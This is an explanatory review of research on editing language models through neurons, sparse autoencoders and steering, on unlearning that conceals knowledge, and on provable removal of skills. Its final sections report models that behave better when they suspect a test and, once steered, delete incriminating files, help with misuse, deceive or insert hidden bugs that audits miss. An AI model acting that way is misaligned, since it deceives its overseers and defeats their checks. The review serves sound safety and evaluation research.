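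Now suppose the same two neurons represent three features, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Ablating the first feature also lowers the reading of the second from 1 to about 0.75. Some features would interfere with each other whichever directions were chosen, because three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers trained SAEs to recover such overlapping directions, assuming that only a few features are active at once. But an SAE describes the model imperfectly, which limits the edits people make with it.

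One limit is that SAEs reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in its activations unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer made a model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. He extrapolated this from scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve is hard.

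An editor can avoid this damage by keeping the original activation and adding only the change to the chosen feature. However, the unexplained remainder may contain part of the property they want to change, which the edit will not touch. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that the remainder is partly predictable from the activation and that larger SAEs mostly struggle in the same contexts as smaller ones, so the remainder is not just noise.

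SAEs can also divide the model's activity in ways that don't suit an edit. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones. In the task about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, one study of GPT-2 small found that a single property of position, with only two possible values, was spread over at least ten SAE features, so switching off one of them would leave most of the property in place. Splitting may not reflect anything in the model, because the SAE training objective can favor it even when the data doesn't call for it. On simulated data with exactly two underlying features, a randomly constructed set of 1,000 features scored better on that objective than the best set of two.

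A related problem, absorption, occurs when a feature fails to activate on some of the words it appears to cover. In Gemma-2-2B, an SAE feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word activated instead. Someone who switched off the S feature would miss "short", and might not notice, since the texts that activate the feature most strongly all fit its label.

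Even a label that accurately describes what activates a feature may not describe how the feature affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features in two Gemma 2 models separately for how well they detect patterns in the input and how strongly they drive the output. Few features score high on both. Features in early layers mostly detect input patterns, while those in later layers are more likely to drive the output. Steering was more effective and coherent with features chosen for their effect on the output.

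### The return to neurons

Earlier comparisons with SAEs made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the whole MLP, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). When Arora, Wu and colleagues used the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for matching a verb to its subject ("The parents are") became about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method then closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

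About 200 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form. When the researchers fixed all the other neurons at their average values, the model still chose the right form, and when they fixed only the 200, it lost almost all of its preference for that form. This is good evidence that the circuit is small, but it doesn't show that these neurons do nothing else, because the tests used four sentence templates and measured only the verb.

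Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in October 2026, estimating from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron can have two main jobs, one for each pole, and each pole will still count as having one.

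He thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that start with one meaning and branch out into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also reinterprets the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. When he and a colleague found this circuit in 2019, they assumed later neurons would recover the car feature, but he now reports that none do.

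If Cammarata is right, editing a neuron would still have side effects, but they should be easier to guess. Switching off a neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, might also affect stories about other voyages or steam engines, because these weakly activate it. He warns, however, that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

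AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron examined. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off. The first test is easy because even a description as vague as "cooking" would do well against random text, but the second shows that the descriptions capture much of what strong activations contribute.

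Neither result shows that one can edit a neuron in isolation. The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so a neuron that isn't needed in one sentence may be essential in the next. The average loss can also change little even when a rarely used ability is badly damaged.

### Does the result hold in other models?

The sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed. Four of the model families are dense, meaning they have no experts and run every neuron on every token.

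| Dense family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. So the two sides are partly describing the same trend with different measures. The number matters more for editing, because an editor has to consider every neuron that contributes to the behaviour.

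The Goodfire figure also leaves out the shared expert, a part of the model that processes every token and that the test left untouched. inneratom-ai included the shared expert and found that the test had kept about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%, so the model is still sparse, though less so than the original figure suggests.

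Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

None of this tests Cammarata's 90% figure. A model could need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token even if each had one clear job, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of that claim. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results came from and proposes testing on gibberish, patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, and adversarial prompts. A neuron with one job on ordinary text could have another on text like this. Steering has also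 lost specificity on such text in other experiments.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons, where the added interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, a neuron could have a single function and still write along a direction that overlaps with other features in the stream. Pushing on that direction would then be less precise than the neuron's label suggests.

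### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most descriptions of neurons come from the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. They used the J-lens, a method from Anthropic's workspace paper that estimates which words a residual stream vector makes more likely.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

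That rate applies to individual cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one function. Even at 1%, a model that used 100,000 neurons on a token would have about 1,000 of them adding unrelated concepts. The J-lens also has errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it averages over many positions in text, some of which contribute very noisy gradients.

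The finding about facts matters more for editing. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This fits the evidence of redundancy from weight editing. Even when a person can interpret the parts of a distributed computation, removing one of them may not stop it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They describe a neuron as a steering vector with a gate, because its activation determines how much of its fixed vector it adds in each context. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the texts that activate them, their descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained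 methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neuron vectors steer a model about as well as trained vectors, and no one has to collect examples to get them because the model already contains them. But trained vectors have many side effects, so similar performance isn't evidence that neuron vectors are more precise. Adding a neuron's vector to every token also bypasses the neuron's gate, which normally limits the vector to contexts where the model uses it.

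### Pushing every neuron in a model

*Neuron Persona Library* shows that a strong push on a single neuron can change what a model says it is. Each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B was pushed up and then down, and the model was asked "Who are you?" each time. Without a push, it introduces itself as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

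The push changed the activation h to

h ± αr(w / |w|)

where w is the vector that the neuron normally adds, r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer and α is the strength. The experiment started at α = 1.25 and tried 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 in turn if the reply was incoherent, keeping the strongest push that gave a coherent one. Dividing by |w| gives every neuron a push of the same length, however little it normally writes.

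Even the weakest of these pushes was half as long as the activation, at least ten times the relative size of those that Khan and colleagues used. The intervention is about as narrow in location as it can be, since it follows a single neuron's direction, but its size makes it very coarse. The test therefore shows that a large enough push along one neuron's direction can change how a model describes itself. It doesn't show that the neuron has anything to do with identity in normal use, or that the layer-7 neuron represents smallpox.

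A large push along a direction can also have a different effect from a small one, as with Hewitt's specially trained vector, so the replies may be a poor guide to what a neuron does at its normal strength.

The persona test has further limits. It used only one prompt, and a neuron that changes the answer to "Who are you?" might affect other answers a little or a lot. About a third of the replies under strong pushes changed when only the grouping of the computations changed, though 536 of 580 clear personas persisted across reruns in three groupings. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them. Pushing along random directions of the same length would help show how many of the personas depend on particular neurons.

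A neuron can be readable without having a separable function, and neither property guarantees that editing it is safe. Suppose a developer wants Llama to stop naming John as the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching off the readable "John" neuron could also affect answers about the password cracker John the Ripper, and other neurons may still produce the Gospel answer. Pushing the neuron's activation hard in the opposite direction might suppress the name, but could also change replies unrelated to anyone called John. The developer can establish whether the edit is safe only by testing those other replies at the strength they intend to use.

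## How can anyone tell that an edit removed a capability?

If an edit stops Llama from naming John as the author of the fourth Gospel, the model may have lost the fact, or the edit may have blocked only one route to it. Ablation can also make an important component seem unimportant if backup components take over its role.

### Components that take over

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early example of what researchers now call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's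 output is replaced with its output on a different prompt.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It ought to have been at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes its input to later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, though on average it was only partial. It surprised them because the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training and so encourages backups to develop.

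Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

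Part of the repair comes from rescaling and needs no backup component. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. The output of a head that supports the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing the head shortens the stream, and the division then enlarges what is left. For example, if the right token's logit is 15, removing a head that contributes 0.5 leaves 14.5. If the division enlarges this by 2%, the logit ends up at 14.79, and the head seems to contribute only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

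Ordinary tests will often show that a behaviour has survived through self-repair, because the model still gives the answer. But repair varies so much from prompt to prompt that a large average drop can hide prompts on which the model recovered completely.

### Knowledge that stays behind

A failed removal is harder to notice when the model stops giving the answers but keeps the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, as measured by WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge.

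According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, there were 23 such models. On the usual version of the test, with 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

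This is a good reason to distrust the low scores, but it doesn't establish how much the models could do with what they retained. Recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing it, and the wording of an answer can give it away. "Most" could also mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of the unlearned models with those of the originals, and found two main kinds of concealment. In the first, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance in the model's activations that spoils the computation that follows, while other text has no such effect. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test produced this kind of concealment.

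In the second kind, the answer still seems to form partway through the network, but the layers near the output suppress it. SimNPO is one of the four methods that showed this pattern. This is consistent with the *LACUNA* experiments, where SimNPO scored near chance at changing the right weights.

Disabling the neurons behind a fact can instead produce a fluent wrong answer. For 15 of 18 test facts, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete the fact. When they did this for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer who fits the remaining clues. A fluent wrong answer can therefore be a sign that the edit damaged the fact itself, whereas gibberish may only mean that it disrupted the computation. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two because both count as wrong answers.

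Facts can also become hard to reach without anyone trying to hide them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned new facts one after another through changes to its weights. The model later failed every test question about some facts it had learned from repeated statements, yet plain statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them. In 68.8% of its wrong answers to these questions, the model gave the newest fact instead. The newer fact seems to have replaced the older one in the model's answers without erasing it.

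### Harder tests

Rewording or translating the questions is a cheap way to look for hidden knowledge. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) puts the questions in another language and finds that a model can pass a fixed forgetting test while the information remains accessible. It proposes that benchmarks test forgetting at three levels:

1. The original questions, where most evaluations stop.
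2. The same content in another form, such as a paraphrase, a translation or an image.
3. Deliberate attempts at recovery, such as adversarial prompts or retraining.

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap in a controlled study. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. The retraining test that Guo and colleagues used belongs to the third level. Deeb and Roger had applied such a test in 2024. Accuracy on supposedly deleted facts returned to 88% of its original level after retraining only on other facts that gave no clue to them.

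The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that an unlearning method protects only against the kinds of attacker that researchers have tried. It adds that nobody can currently certify that a deployed method has removed knowledge rather than just concealed it. More demanding tests would catch more failures, but it is unclear whether any number of tests would be enough to certify removal.

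### What a proof of removal requires

In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) tried to replace tests with proofs. Their simplest networks take two numbers between 0 and 1, pass them through a hidden layer of 16 neurons, and give one output for skill A and another for skill B. A skill is active when its output is above zero. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, written ρ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

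They define three terms:

- **Removal** means that, after the edit, A's output is zero or less at every input in a region where it used to be above zero.
- **Preservation** means that B's output is still above zero throughout the region where B should be active, and zero or less throughout the region where it should not.
- The **certified radius** is the furthest that one can extend such a region in every direction with the claim still provably true.

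For example, suppose B should be active when the second input is above 0.5, and the claim covers inputs from 0.6 upwards. The region can grow by at most 0.1 before it includes inputs where B should be inactive. In one of the unedited networks, B's certified radius is 0.0996, so the network switches almost exactly at the 0.5 threshold.

To prove a claim, Uddin and colleagues give the network's exact weights to a program called an SMT solver and use it to search for an input that breaks the claim. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for any fixed combination the network is just a linear formula. The solver can therefore cover every input in the region, including those between test points. It either proves that no input breaks the claim or returns one that does.

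### Why no list of tests is enough

Any finite set of tests leaves gaps between the values it tries. Uddin and colleagues show that three neurons are enough to hide a skill in one of these gaps:

tent(x) = β[ρ(x − (c − w)) − 2ρ(x − c) + ρ(x − (c + w))]

Here x is the first input. The function is zero up to c − w, rises in a straight line to βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w, and stays there.

Suppose the tests include x = 0.700 and x = 0.702 but nothing in between. With c = 0.701, w = 0.0006 and β = 1,000, the tent is 0.6 high and covers only the values from 0.7004 to 0.7016. Add the tent to A's output and lower that output by 0.3 everywhere. While the neurons that normally produce skill A are working, they more than offset the 0.3. After an edit ablates them, the output is −0.3 at every tested point but +0.3 at x = 0.701, and the skill survives between 0.7007 and 0.7013.

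Uddin and colleagues built such a network and edited it. The edited network passed tests at every point on a 201 × 201 grid of inputs (40,401 points) and at 300 random inputs, and the solver proved that skill B was intact. But the solver then found an input at which skill A survived, in a band 0.0006 wide between grid points 0.002 apart.

Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't solve the problem. If a tester who follows fixed rules approves a network that has lost the skill, someone can add a tent that is zero at every input the tester tried and high enough to bring the skill back somewhere else. The tester will see the same answers, try the same inputs and approve the new network too. So no finite test that is deterministic (makes no random choices) and black-box (looks only at outputs) can certify removal, except one that never approves anything.

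A network built to fool a test gives little evidence of how often this happens by accident, so Uddin and colleagues trained 80 networks for each number of inputs from two to five and searched for edits that passed the tests but failed the proof. They found none in the networks with two or three inputs, and three in the 160 networks with four or five. All three edits passed a full grid, 1,000 random inputs and the checks on skill B. Two million more random inputs also missed the surviving pockets, which puts each pocket below about 1.5 millionths of the input space with 95% confidence.

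The impossibility result doesn't cover random testing, because nobody can place a tent to avoid inputs that haven't been picked yet. But 1,000 random inputs would miss a pocket of 1.5 millionths about 99.85% of the time. Random tests can put a limit on the size of a surviving pocket but can't rule one out. A pocket this small would hardly matter if inputs arrived at random, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately.

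Unlike these networks, language models take prompts made of separate tokens, so in principle someone could try every prompt of a given length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, so any practical test leaves nearly all of them untried. The trigger-like mechanisms show that training can make a model treat one kind of text quite differently from the rest.

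The result also does not cover methods that inspect a network's weights or activations, which can help with models too large for a solver. 新智元 describes an experiment in which Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 68 fine-tuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as giving clues to a secret word without ever saying it. Claude identified the behaviour in 40% of its attempts when it saw only the models' outputs, 61% when it could also push each model along the direction that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it also had readings from individual neurons. The improvement is substantial, although the same Claude model judged the answers.

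### Comparing edits by proof

A proof can also measure the damage an edit does. If the edit shrinks B's certified radius, B has less room for error, even if it still passes every test. The table gives this radius before and after several edits.

| Network | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Ablating A's circuit | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| One hidden layer | Difference-of-means steering, dose 4 | 0.0996 | 0.0908 |
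| One hidden layer | Difference-of-means steering, dose 16 | 0.0996 | 0.0656 |
| Two hidden layers | Ablating a four-neuron circuit | 0.0938 | 0.0742 |
| Small transformer | Ablating one attention head and three MLP neurons | 0.034 | 0.013 |

In the first network, A's circuit has no connection to B's output, so ablating it does not affect B. Difference-of-means steering reduced B's radius even at the smallest dose that removed A, and the loss grew almost in proportion to the dose until B failed. In the transformer, no dose of steering both removed A and preserved B, but the circuit edit also reduced B's radius by more than 60%. Ablating only the head or only the neurons left A working.

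Clamping SAE features also had a drawback. In another small network, where skill A was split across three features, the clamp removed A but left B with a smaller radius than ablation did (0.064 versus 0.100).

Uddin and colleagues describe the results as a contrast between surgical edits and steering. Their own algebra for networks with one hidden layer points to a different explanation. If s is the dose of steering, B's output at a given input changes by

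sκ, where κ = the sum, over the active neurons, of (the neuron's weight to B) × (the vector's entry for that neuron)

This holds until the dose is large enough to switch some neuron on or off. If B's output at an input is 0.5 and κ is −0.05, a dose of 10 brings the output to zero and B fails there. But if the vector changes only neurons with no connection to B, κ is zero and no dose affects B.

The same holds for skill A. Targeted suppression is a form of steering that subtracts s from the activity of only the chosen neurons. Once s is at least as large as the highest value those neurons reach on any input, ReLU sets all their outputs to zero, and the steered network is identical to the ablated one. In these small networks, the choice of neurons therefore matters more than whether the edit is an ablation or a steering vector. The difference-of-means vector does worse because it also pushes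 neurons that B uses. How far this extends to deeper networks, where later layers process whatever the suppression leaves behind, is an open question.

### When a larger dose restores the skill

A higher dose of targeted suppression doesn't always remove a skill more thoroughly. Uddin and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose values before ReLU are always 1, 2 and 3. Their weights to skill A are 4, −4 and 2, and A's output has a fixed offset of −1. If someone subtracts s from all three neurons, the output is

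−1 + 4ρ(1 − s) − 4ρ(2 − s) + 2ρ(3 − s)

| Dose s | First neuron adds | Second neuron adds | Third neuron adds | Output for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −8 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Dose 1 removes the skill by silencing the first neuron, which supported it. Dose 2 restores the skill because it also silences the second neuron, which had been lowering the output, and leaves the third active. At dose 2.5 the third neuron is so weak that it only cancels the offset. The output is then zero, which counts as removal, and the skill stays absent at every higher dose.

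If every suppressed neuron supports the skill, stronger suppression can't bring the skill back, because it only removes more support. But real networks also contain components that work against an answer, such as the MLPs that McGrath and colleagues observed. This is another reason to retest an edit whenever its strength changes.

### Limits of the proofs

The definition of removal concerns only the output, so a network could satisfy it and still keep all its information about the skill. Uddin and colleagues partly address this with a stricter measure, certified influence: the most that A's output can change when only the forbidden part of the input changes. The edit reduced certified influence to exactly zero in the small transformer. In a toy network whose two skills share neurons, it fell only from 63 to 10, even though the solver certified removal. A's output in that network never rose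 above zero, but it still varied with the forbidden input.

Even zero influence on the output doesn't show that earlier layers have lost the information. An edit that blocked the answer just before the output, like the second kind of concealment in the unlearned models, could pass both checks. The proofs also apply only to the current weights, so retraining could restore the skill.

The networks are tiny as well. The transformer in the table uses 8 numbers per token and reads six tokens, whereas GPT-2 XL uses 1,600 numbers per token. The solver ran out of time on a version with 16 numbers per token, two heads and eight tokens. The solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of points where the network's computation can branch.

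For a more standard transformer with two layers and 64 numbers per token, Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation, which calculates upper and lower limits on the output. The method can fail to certify a true claim but never certifies a false one. They proved removal for disturbances of up to 0.0091 in the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and their attacks first succeeded at 0.03. Nobody knows whether the removal holds between those values. Replacing even one token with its nearest alternative changes the numbers by 2.94, about 324 times the largest certified disturbance, so the proof does not cover slightly different prompts. A search found no separable set of heads and neurons for skill A, so the researchers blocked attention at particular positions in the text instead of editing a circuit.

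The hardest limit to overcome may be that a proof needs an exact definition of the skill. These experiments used tasks such as deciding whether a text contains more « marks than » marks, or adding two numbers and taking the remainder. No comparably exact rule determines whether a reply shows hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity, and people can reasonably disagree about individual replies. Uddin and colleagues say that applying their method to real harms would first require a reliable way to judge replies, even if it gave only a probability.

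## When is a coarse intervention good enough for safety work?

A developer who steers a model for an afternoon of testing can tolerate side effects that would be unacceptable in a permanent edit, so the same steering vector can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. In safety work, people use or propose coarse interventions to test a model before release, to correct its behaviour during use, and to remove a dangerous capability permanently.

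### Testing a model that suspects a test

Before releasing a model, developers place it in staged situations where it could do something wrong, such as destroying evidence of its own misconduct. These tests are much less informative if the model recognises them and behaves well for that reason. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on any of 100 staged prompts, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11%. But on more than 80% of the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also said that it seemed to be in a test.

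To find out how much this suspicion mattered, Anthropic tried to suppress it. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and four of these ten had become more active on such tests during training. Each of the remaining four directions was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against one direction at a time, at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error, looking for large effects without garbled text, and left out transcripts that a classifier judged garbled.

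Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective directions, the model took misaligned actions on 8 to 9% of the prompts. With most of the others, the rate was between 1 and 5% or stayed at zero. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features, reduced these mentions less and caused no misaligned actions.

The often-quoted rise from 0 to 8% is therefore the largest effect among 14 directions. It isn't an estimate of how often the released model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real. Even for a single direction, 8 cases in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 4 to 15%. The effect also depended on the test:

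| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, so suspicion seems to explain little of the newer model's improvement there. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering, and in some cases it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the model's behaviour improved during training partly because it grew more suspicious and partly for other reasons.

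The researchers then steered the model less strongly during 50 longer audits, in which another model invents a scenario and plays it out over many turns. Several directions again increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest increased it clearly more than random features did. In one audit, the steered model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" and acknowledged that this broke the rules. Mostly, though, the steered model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

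### Whether the push itself causes the misbehaviour

These results are useful only if the steering removed the model's suspicion and left its other tendencies alone. Perhaps any strong steering would make a model behave badly. The random features are good evidence against this, but their lengths match only those of the ten SAE directions. Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of the four prompt-based directions. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, so the most effective direction may have lacked a control of equal size. Matching length is also a weaker control than matching how much the steering disturbs the model's output.

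The choice of strength may also have exaggerated the effect. Google DeepMind advises tuning the steering only for how well it suppresses awareness, not for the misbehaviour rate. Anthropic tuned for observable effects in general. If those included misbehaviour, the reported rates will be somewhat too high.

A second worry is that a direction may combine suspicion with something else, such as ethical caution. Removing that direction would then make the model less ethical as well as less suspicious, even if the unsteered model would never misbehave in real use. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to represent ethics. The financial-crimes test is also somewhat reassuring. The model seldom mentioned a test there, so there was less suspicion to remove, and steering caused no misbehaviour.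 If steering simply removed ethical caution, it might have caused some, though perhaps the model refuses financial crimes too firmly for modest steering to matter.

A third possibility is that steering stops the model from thinking the situation through. In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window. Without steering, it refused and explained why. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing the decision. When this model misbehaves without steering, it usually does discuss the decision. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every obvious action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. Comparing the results with steering along random features doesn't fully rule this out, because the impairment could be specific to directions that normally make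 the model stop and examine its situation.

Anthropic used better controls for its next models. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes control vectors made from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These control vectors are made by the same procedure as the test vectors and differ from them mainly in meaning. Anthropic added the vectors at every layer, at about the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible.

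One of the four awareness vectors had a clear effect. It came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and slightly increased power-seeking and unprompted deception. Opus 4.6 still misbehaved less overall than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other awareness vectors and the neutral controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero regardless of steering.

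That last result is less reassuring because steering did not completely remove the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Steering almost eliminated spoken suspicion and substantially reduced unspoken suspicion, but the rate of unspoken suspicion remained fairly high. The measure is generous, since it counts a transcript as aware if the oracle's description of any of 50 sampled tokens suggests awareness. Still, the model was probably aware of the test in many of the runs without blackmail.

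It is also unclear how well the increase in misuse predicts what will happen in real use. Anthropic points out that checking for a test may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse. If so, the steering removed a safeguard that would also work after deployment, and the steered result overstates the problem. If only tests trigger the check, the steered result is closer to what users will see. The neutral controls can't distinguish these explanations, because both attribute the effect to the vector's meaning.

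### Steering as a routine test

Anthropic has continued to use the method. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a pattern like the one in Opus 4.6. Suppressing awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than in earlier models.

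Anthropic says in the update that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably detect misbehaviour that appears only when a model believes a situation is real. It also had not used steering in its most realistic audits, where the model works with real tools and sometimes with copies of the company's own code. It relies mainly on monitoring the model in actual use inside the company, where there is no test for the model to recognise, and treats steering as supporting evidence for stranger and more extreme situations.

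Researchers could test how often the method works by training a model to misbehave only when it doesn't suspect a test, and then checking whether auditors who use steering discover this. Anthropic has run four exercises of this general kind with deliberately misaligned models. Its audits succeeded in the first three, but in the fourth they missed a model that inserted bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Suppressing suspicion would not necessarily have helped, since the model's behavior depended on those repeated sessions and not on whether it suspected a test.

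The need for such methods is growing. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and the model did not always put this awareness into words. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

For this purpose, a coarse vector is often good enough to reveal a problem. If a steered model deletes evidence, the developer can investigate, and a false alarm only wastes some work. A clean result is much less informative, because the vector may have failed to remove the suspicion, or the test may not have included the situation in which the model misbehaves.

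### Correcting a model during use

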